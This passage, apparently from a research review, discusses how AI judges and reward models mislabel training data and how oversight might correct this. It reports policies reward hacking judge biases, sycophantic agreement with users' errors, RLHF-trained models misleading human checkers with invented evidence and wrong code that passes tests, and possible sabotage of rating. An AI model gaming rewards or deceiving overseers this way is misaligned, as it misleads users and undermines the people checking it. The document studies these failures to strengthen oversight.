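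Tools therefore reduce failures when a web page or a calculation can settle the question. They help less when sources disagree, when the relevant facts aren't online, or when no program can check the argument. A judge that abstains leaves more of these questions unlabelled, which is safer than labelling them wrongly, but the policy learns less about them.

### Can a judge know the facts and still label wrongly?

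Melikidze and colleagues average the judge's scores for truthfulness, honesty, instruction following and helpfulness, as Cui and colleagues did for UltraFeedback. A judge can therefore detect an error and still give the answer containing it the higher average score. The wording of the scales makes this more likely.

Their helpfulness scale gives higher scores to more complete answers. An accurate answer that meets the task's requirements gets 3, one that is also extensive gets 4, and one that is accurate and in-depth gets 5. If the full answer to a question is "Cyril Ramaphosa", a reply with only the name could score 3 for helpfulness and 5 on each of the other three scales, an average of 4.5. A longer reply that adds some background, including a wrong date, could score 5 for helpfulness. If the judge notices the date only when scoring truthfulness and takes off one point, the longer reply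 averages 4.75 and ranks higher. Any added detail can raise the helpfulness score, but a false one lowers a score only if the judge catches it.

The scales are also hard on answers that admit ignorance. On the honesty scale, "I don't know" gets 3, the same as a confident answer with minor errors. The other three scales have no level for it, so the judge has to improvise. These are plausible scores for four replies to a question that the model can't answer:

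| Reply | Truthfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Confident and entirely wrong, and the judge notices | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Confident and about half wrong, and the judge notices | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Confident and entirely wrong, and the judge doesn't notice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |

In the third row, the judge is right about the facts, but the label still favours the half-invented reply. Melikidze and colleagues were aware of a related problem, that expressed doubt could lower the judge's scores, so they generated answers without UltraFeedback's instruction for models to state their confidence.

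Even the honesty scale by itself can encourage guessing if the judge misses errors. A confident correct answer gets 5, a confident wrong one gets 1, and "I don't know" gets 3. If a guess is right with probability p and the judge always knows, the expected score of guessing is

5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

This is above 3 only when p is more than 0.5, so the model should guess when it is more likely right than wrong. Now suppose the judge misses a share m of the wrong answers and gives them 5. The expected score becomes

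5p + (1 − p)(1 + 4m)

If the judge misses a quarter of the errors, guessing has a higher expected reward than answering "I don't know" whenever p, the chance of being right, is above one-third. If it misses half, guessing has the higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of being right. A judge is most likely to miss errors on questions it can't answer, and the policy may not be able to answer them either, so the incentive to guess is strongest where the policy should answer "I don't know".

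Many benchmarks that don't use a judge create the same incentive. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, give no credit for declining to answer. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0.

A policy can also gain by stating a claim more strongly than the evidence allows. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, seven judges usually noticed when a claim was extended to cover more but largely missed when it was stated more strongly. In an invented example, changing "may reduce pain in adults" to "may reduce pain in adults and children" extends the claim, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" strengthens it. If judges overlook the second kind of change, a policy can drop the "may" with little penalty, even when the evidence supports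 only "may".

Cautious answers can also be wrong, so rewarding all of them wouldn't fix this. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge given only this answer found no fault with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the answer because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

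## What happens to a model trained on biased labels?

A judge's mistakes do more damage when they follow a pattern the policy can learn, because the pattern becomes part of the reward and training amplifies it. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of pairs.

### What do random mistakes do?

Suppose a judge records the wrong winner with a fixed probability ε, whatever the answers look like. If answer A should win with probability p, the labels show it winning with probability

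(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, but A stays ahead, as it does for any ε below 0.5. A developer can make up for the weaker signal by collecting roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² = 2.8 times as many labels. At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information, so collecting more doesn't help. A noise-corrected training loss in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, so it is undefined at ε = 0.5.

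Experiments broadly agree with the formula. When *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed preference labels at random in several datasets, the reward models were fairly robust, and their predicted win probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and code. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama 3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The formula describes the average signal, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will succeed.

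Real labeling errors rarely occur at a fixed rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studied label reversals that depend on features of the answers, such as their length, and found that direct preference optimization got worse quickly as these reversals became more common.

### How does a small bias grow?

If a judge gives bullet points a bonus of 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, an answer with bullet points wins sigmoid(0.3) ≈ 57% of comparisons against an equally good answer without them. A developer who checked 100 such labels could easily attribute 57 wins to chance.

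The reward model has to score bullet points 0.3 higher to match their 57% win rate in the labels. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this bonus; it only makes the estimate more precise.

The next step is the standard objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Its exact solution is

trained policy ∝ starting policy × e^(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities for each prompt must still add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds of bullet points by e^3 ≈ 20. If the starting policy used them in 20% of its answers, the odds rise from 0.25 to 5, and the trained policy uses them in 83%. The result depends heavily on β:

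| β | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of answers with bullet points, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99% |

This calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The reward model has enough labels and capacity to learn the bonus exactly.
- The bonus is the same for every prompt, and answers with and without bullet points are otherwise equally good.
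- Training finds the exact optimum of the objective.
- The rewards keep their Bradley-Terry scale, since doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β.

Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the shift may be smaller.

Training amplifies real quality in the same way, so an answer that is better by 0.3 also becomes 20 times as likely relative to its rival. The bias does harm when it favours the worse answer. If the plain answer is better by 0.2, the reward for the one with bullet points is still 0.1 higher, and training multiplies its odds by e^1 ≈ 2.7. If the plain answer is better by 1, its reward is 0.7 higher and training strongly favours it. A small bias therefore matters most when answers are close in quality. It may also matter more than its size suggests, because adding bullet points is much easier for a policy than giving a better answer.

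### Does this happen in practice?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average e^(reward / β) than the answers that don't. When β is large, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the rest, so a behaviour can become more common even if its average reward is lower.

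One study tested whether biased rewards make a model more sycophantic, which here means more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For each factual question, it generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The study then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with the mistake more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

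Shapira and colleagues trace this bias towards agreement to human annotators and see it as an argument for AI feedback. But AI feedback helps only if the judge favours agreement less than people do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

A cleaner test adds a known bias to a judge and changes nothing else. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for answers with a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each one on an instruction-following dataset and a medical dataset.

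The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally found a feature sooner if it was already common in good answers. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on each dataset. In the other two runs, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover. This fits the formula, since multiplying a probability close to zero by 20 still gives a small number.

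These are the benchmark scores after training on the matching dataset:

| Training | Instruction following (IFBench) | Medical answers (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for blessings | not exploited | 43.2 |

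On instruction following, every policy that exploited a bonus ended up worse than before training. On medical answers, two of the three policies kept a small part of the improvement. The bonus was large, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5. The experiment therefore shows what a strong bias can do to a small policy, but gives little evidence of how much damage a typical bias does.

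### Why isn't the judge's error rate enough?

Two judges with similar error rates can have very different effects on a policy. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums, using a checker designed to make mistakes. In some runs, the checker accepted every answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with a correct checker solved 85.6% of the problems, compared with 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

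Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a different effect from rewarding "python" because the two words accompanied different behaviour. Answers that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, though rewarding the word removed much of the incentive to improve. Answers with "python" contained code that the model couldn't run, followed by a made-up result, so rewarding that word taught the model to stop calculating.

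In another run, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then had it accept only near misses on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models learned less. A developer therefore can't predict the harm from the error rate alone.

The harm also depends on whether the judge rejects correct answers or accepts false ones. When a checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format, which only delayed its progress. Accepting false statements is more dangerous because the model can learn to produce more of them. For example, the extra wrong answers that the search-based grader FactForm accepts would do more harm in training if they shared a feature the model could learn.

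### When do the score and the quality diverge?

It is hard to tell whether a rising score from an ordinary judge reflects better answers, because nobody knows each answer's true quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) handled this by treating a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples that it had scored from 0 to 9. The smaller judges supplied the rewards used to train three policies, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

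Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. When policies were trained with judges that didn't reason, the training judge's score kept rising and reached the maximum of 9 for most policies, while the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. By the end of training, all of these policies showed severe reward hacking.

Larger judges led to a higher peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either, nor did giving the judge a rubric that the gold-standard judge had written for each prompt.

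Policies trained with reasoning judges got high scores from the gold-standard judge, at least when the smaller judges had learned from its written reasoning. But manual inspection showed that these policies had also learned to get high scores from strong judges without giving better answers. Their high scores therefore aren't evidence that they succeeded, although the first group's fall in gold-standard score is still good evidence that those policies failed.

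Tests on fixed answers did not predict these results. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge almost equally well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the gold-standard judge's ratings fell for policies trained with the first judge and rose for those trained with the second.

One possible reason is that a judge, like a reward model, can become less accurate as the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That test didn't involve training, so it doesn't show how quickly a judge gets worse as a policy improves.

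A stronger judge can still be useful as a check. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge learned to write very long replies and repeat earlier parts of the conversation. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had no role in the training. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the policy found other ways to raise its score. Developers can't rely on a stronger model alone, however, because the gold-standard judge failed to detect a similar problem.

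### What if a model labels its own training data?

In the usual method, the judge stays the same while the policy improves. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model for both jobs, hoping that better answers and better judgments would reinforce each other. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each round then had three steps:

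1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. It scores each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the scores are averaged.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

The table shows the results after two rounds. GPT-4 judged the comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

| Measure | Before self-labelling | After one round | After two rounds |
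|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

The model's win rate doubled with GPT-4 as the judge, and the model became slightly better at predicting human rankings. In a small blind comparison on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later versions. But the answers more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 3.6 points.

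The scoring prompt may have contributed to this, because it gave one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but no separate point for factual accuracy. But the training prompts also had little to do with the benchmark, and longer answers may do worse on a test of short factual answers. The MMLU score didn't change, so the model probably didn't lose knowledge broadly.

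Later methods try to improve the self-assigned reward. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier versions did poorly at mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simpler reward, the log-probability the model assigns to an answer.

If the reward is log π, where π is the model's current probability for an answer, and β = 1, the standard objective makes the new probability proportional to π². Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4. The odds in favor of the first answer start at 1.5 and rise to 2.25 after one round and 1.5^8 ≈ 26 after three, which is a probability of 96%. This helps if the first answer is correct, but the same training would make the model just as confident in a wrong answer, because the reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

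Rewards based on a majority vote work in a similar way. The model answers a problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on a maths competition. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This is because when the majority answer is wrong, most of the other wrong answers don't match it and correctly receive no reward.

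This advantage doesn't last if the model settles on the same wrong answers. In a longer run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. All the self-generated rewards that study tested eventually led to collapse when training used a large set of problems. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Across three models, training with majority voting made them lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gain the ability to solve only 0.7%, yet average accuracy stayed level or rose, presumably because the models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve.

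### Do AI labels make the trained model less accurate?

The two most direct studies can't show whether AI labels harm accuracy more than human labels do. Yuan and colleagues measured factual accuracy but had no matching model trained on human preference labels. Lee and colleagues trained matching policies on both kinds of labels but didn't check whether their answers were true.

Human labels can cause the same problem, since people tend to miss errors in confident answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make models more persuasive, so that people accept more of their wrong answers. A drop in accuracy after training on AI labels therefore doesn't by itself show that human labels would have been better.

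Where answers can be checked, the judge's accuracy clearly affects the outcome of training. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi, judges that had reference answers and were right at most 81% of the time made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. These thresholds come from one set of tasks and won't apply everywhere, especially since the pattern of errors also matters. But the results suggest that a judge can be right on most pairs and still make the policy worse.

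A better judge doesn't make up for missing criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also described by Gupta and Joshi, trained policies on medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, that share didn't grow. Even so, when other judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answer to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

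Training on model labels has also worked in several cases. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 20–25% of the human labels in two datasets, choosing ones that a reward model disagreed with, and policies trained on the changed labels improved more than those trained on the originals. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, models that judged their own answers using high-quality reference answers did better than models that judged without references, and about as well as those trained with a specialised reward model. This suggests that it is less risky for a model to label its own answers when it has some outside information. However, the two benchmarks in that study, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, usually rely on model judges too, so the scores are better evidence that answers are preferred than that they are true.

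An improvement on questions with known answers is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that the labels were good. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but the Qwen model could reconstruct more than half of the benchmark's problems from their openings, so it had probably seen them before. To find out whether a judge's labels taught a model anything, developers need to compare the model with a copy trained on random labels, using questions written after the model's original training.

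## Why is human oversight argued to remain necessary?

Biased labels can make a model worse while its scores keep rising, and many researchers conclude that people must stay involved in the labelling. That can mean three jobs, which differ greatly in cost:

- labelling every pair, where a person picks the better answer in each comparison
- verifying references, where a person checks one correct answer per question and a judge uses it to grade any number of responses
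- auditing samples, where a person carefully labels a random sample of pairs so that developers can estimate how often the judge is wrong

There are four common arguments for human oversight, and they don't all require the same work from people. For a dataset with 100,000 pairs on 20,000 questions, making one human decision per pair takes 100,000 decisions, while making one per question takes 20,000. If the judge errs on about 10% of pairs, a human audit of 1,000 random pairs would usually be enough to estimate that rate to within two percentage points.

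### Can models find errors they share?

A judge model that has learned the same mistake as the policy will usually accept it, and a panel of judges helps little if its members share the mistake too. According to the first argument, something outside the models is therefore needed to keep the labels accurate.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that errors shared by a judge and the models it grades can even reverse the models' ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right on 80 of 100 questions. The models are right on the same 80 questions and on some of the other 20. On those 20, the judge marks a model's wrong answers as correct, because they match its own, and marks the model's right answers as wrong. A model that gets more of the 20 right therefore receives a lower score.

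| Questions the model answers correctly | Score the judge gives it |
|---|---|
| 85 | 95 |
| 95 | 85 |
| 100 | 80 |

Training on these scores would reward a policy for copying the judge's mistakes. Real models are rarely better than the judge in such a simple way, but the effect remains. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3-70B, which answered 79% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU correctly, to grade ten leading models, and the resulting ranking was badly distorted.

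Style bias raises a similar problem, because we can't tell from a judge's verdicts alone how much of its preference for long answers is justified. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on several datasets. The correction helped on LLMBar, where length had little to do with which answer people labelled as better. It hurt on SummEval, where longer summaries received higher human scores (a correlation of 0.79).

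The correction also made results slightly worse on Nectar, but that dataset's rankings come from GPT-4, which itself favors detail. The result therefore can't show whether the longer answers were better. A developer who treats another model's rankings as the truth builds that model's preferences into the standard.

Researchers can easily end up testing model judges against model-generated labels, even when they are trying to avoid it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for using fixed, programmatic checks alongside model judges. But in its own tests of code quality, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a real weakness. All the agents and judges also came from one model family, so some of the measured agreement could come from shared errors.

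The best reply to the first argument is that outside information doesn't have to come from a person. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews judges that use explicit checks to reach a verdict instead of just reading the answer. A judge that runs a program or finds a reliable document gains information that neither it nor the policy had. This reply holds wherever such a check exists.

Labels therefore need to be checked against something outside the models, and a person has to provide that check where no other is available. This is a reason for people to verify references and audit samples. There is little reason for them to label every pair, especially if they only read the answers, because people can share a model's misconceptions.

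### How many true labels can a judge save?

The second argument is mathematical. Because true labels cost more than a judge's verdicts, a developer who wants to estimate what share of a model's answers are correct collects many verdicts and uses a few true labels to correct for the judge's errors. If the judge accepts 91% of all answers, and the checked sample shows that this rate is one percentage point too high, the corrected estimate is 90%.

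This corrects the judge's bias on average, but the correction is noisy because it depends on the small sample. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using a random sample can make the true labels go further than by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The limit holds however many verdicts the developer collects. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the factor therefore at most 2, if

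0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the truth ≤ model's true score

So when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can save at most half of the true labels.

It often saves much less. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, in which the model and the judge are both right 90% of the time:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
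| Answer is wrong | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The squared correlation is

ρ² = (855 × 45 − 45 × 55)² / (900 × 100 × 910 × 90) ≈ 0.18

and the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 1.2. With unlimited verdicts from this judge, 1,000 true labels are worth about as much as 1,200 without it.

If all 100 of the judge's mistakes were rejections of right answers, the factor would rise to 1.8. The judge would then catch every wrong answer, but half of its 200 rejections would be mistaken. The difficulty is that the judge makes as many mistakes as it is supposed to find.

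Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with the truth at almost any rate and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge with 85% agreement, the well-known figure for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, can also overrate or underrate a model by up to 15 points. Without further assumptions, it is therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart.

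In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a model as a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of 2 in almost every case. With yes-or-no verdicts, the exception was Llama 2 7B when it was judged by the leading models of 2024, which were much stronger. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

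However, the limit rises quickly when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes only a share ε of the model's mistakes, the maximum factor is 2/ε, which is 4 for half as many mistakes and 20 for a tenth as many. A leading model that judges a small policy may therefore save many labels. Judging can also be easier than answering, for example when a short test shows whether a long program works. The limit applies most clearly to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to use as a judge.

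The theorem is also about measuring a model's average score, not about training. A policy can learn from labels that are often wrong, as long as the mistakes don't form a pattern it can exploit. The result supports auditing samples and shows that a judge of equal ability can't shrink the audit by much, but it doesn't show that people must label the training pairs. True labels also don't have to come from people. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to poorly instructed crowdworkers. If their majority vote is less accurate than the model, their labels are a poor substitute for true ones.

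### Who decides what people want?

Some labels are supposed to record what a group of people would prefer, and those people are the final authority on whether the labels are right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe human preferences as a case where people are more accurate than AI by definition. They add that values keep changing, and they doubt that a model could work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

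Even truthfulness means different things to different people, although facts don't depend on preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the 1,500 participants in the PRISM survey wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by a category for being helpful and friendly, at 23%.

Most of those who asked for truthfulness simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Others explained what they wanted:

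- an account of all sides, so that users can form their own opinion
- reliable sources, preferably ones that reflect expert consensus
- claims that have gone through science, peer review or fact-checking
- knowledge that is unpopular or politically incorrect

If someone asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, a model could describe the dispute or report what most economists believe. Each answer would satisfy some readers and might disappoint others. Both a model judge and a human annotator need some rule for rating the truthfulness of such answers.

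The evidence is limited because the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each. Two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49). Most participants didn't elaborate, so it is hard to know how widespread the disagreement about truth is. For a simple factual question, such as who is president of South Africa, most of these definitions of truth lead to the same answer.

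A model may be able to learn to predict what people would say, which would be much cheaper than asking them every time, but only new answers from people can show whether its predictions are still right. The third argument therefore supports asking people about the standard itself and auditing samples with the people whose preferences the labels represent.

Having people label every pair is a poor way to meet the need for human oversight. A choice between two answers doesn't record what the person meant by truth. It also doesn't record whether they want a behaviour always or only on request, a distinction that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found people often make. Collecting more of these choices would give a better estimate of the average preference but wouldn't reveal the disagreement behind it.

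### Who answers for the standard?

The fourth argument is that someone must be accountable for the standard a preference dataset applies. Every dataset has one, even if nobody wrote it down. For instance, someone has to decide whether a useful answer with a small error should beat an accurate refusal. Such decisions affect users, so the argument holds that a person or an organisation must be able to explain them, correct them and accept responsibility if they cause harm. A language model judge can apply a standard, but nobody can hold it responsible through fines, dismissal or elections.

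The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and overseers must be able to interpret a system's output and override it. This duty applies to systems in use and doesn't require people to label training data.

The strongest reply is that the person in charge may not be paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. Users who have to approve one action after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Long use of automation can also weaken the skills they need when it fails, and degraded oversight can then feed back into training. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but labelling thousands of similar pairs is also repetitive.

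This reply counts against purely formal oversight, in which someone signs off on labels without examining them. Accountability seems easier to achieve through audits than by having people label every pair, because a named person can explain the criteria for a dataset and respond to an audit of 1,000 pairs, but can hardly answer for 100,000 quick choices by other people.

Jain and colleagues also argue for keeping people involved because future models might sabotage the rating process, in which case another model's approval would be weak reassurance. People can sabotage things too, but societies have much more experience of guarding against that. This concern supports audits that don't depend entirely on AI. However, people can be responsible for their labels and have good intentions but still label inaccurately.

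### How good are people at checking facts?

Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. More careful human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI rater that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as the rater's confidence.

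| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater when confident, majority vote of people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's evidence shown to the people | 91.3% |

In the last two rows, people rated only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they could improve the result because they did better where its confidence was low. The gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points, and it might be smaller on new sentences because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used for the test.

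The kind of help people received also mattered. Jain and colleagues gave different groups different parts of the AI's work and compared their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, search results and quotations raised an individual's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without help.

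Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but where the AI was wrong, it lowered their accuracy significantly below the unassisted level. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy.

These effects changed with practice. In a later round, individuals working without assistance reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and showing people the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the complete output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. Practice may also account for some of the 91.3%, since people from the earlier experiments could take part. Assistance that helps new annotators may therefore not keep helping as they gain experience.

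### Does more time solve the problem?

Careful research can worsen over-reliance on a model by making people more certain of a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knew that the model was usually but not always right, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes.

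GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who saw only its answers averaged 74%, and those who also received its suggestions about what to check averaged 73%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The second wave of participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the increase in confidence.

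Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An incorrect answer usually contains some correct statements, and a participant who confirmed one of them may have taken this as evidence for the conclusion.

A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers averaged 73%, about the same as the others. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better, but the result suggests that an auditor should reach a verdict before seeing the judge's, especially since an audit is meant to find the judge's mistakes.

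In an earlier experiment by the same group, 192 people questioned a model before answering. They too were slightly less accurate than the model, at 71% against 75%. Some first read arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but didn't significantly improve it overall.

### What if the model has learned to convince people?

Checking becomes harder if training has already rewarded the model for human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with two tasks. A model either answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, or wrote programs. People had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program, and the researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

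| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Share of human verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
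| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues used only questions the model got wrong both before and after training to make the last column a fair comparison.

The trained model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a checker wrote. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

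The programming result depends on a proxy for human approval. Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings for programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because their checkers wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdict and another's.

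The models had only 7 billion parameters, and experts with unlimited time might not have made the same mistakes. Still, the experiment seriously weakens the case for having people label every pair quickly. It shows that people's approval of answers can rise without the answers becoming more truthful, and that similar people doing a final check can miss this. Auditors need better evidence and more time than ordinary labellers, or they will repeat the same mistakes.

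### Does accuracy need anyone's approval?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop using approval as the target when they want accuracy. People say they want accurate answers, but in the moment they often reward answers that fit what they already believe. Developers should therefore test a model's claims against the world, for example by checking whether its forecasts come true.

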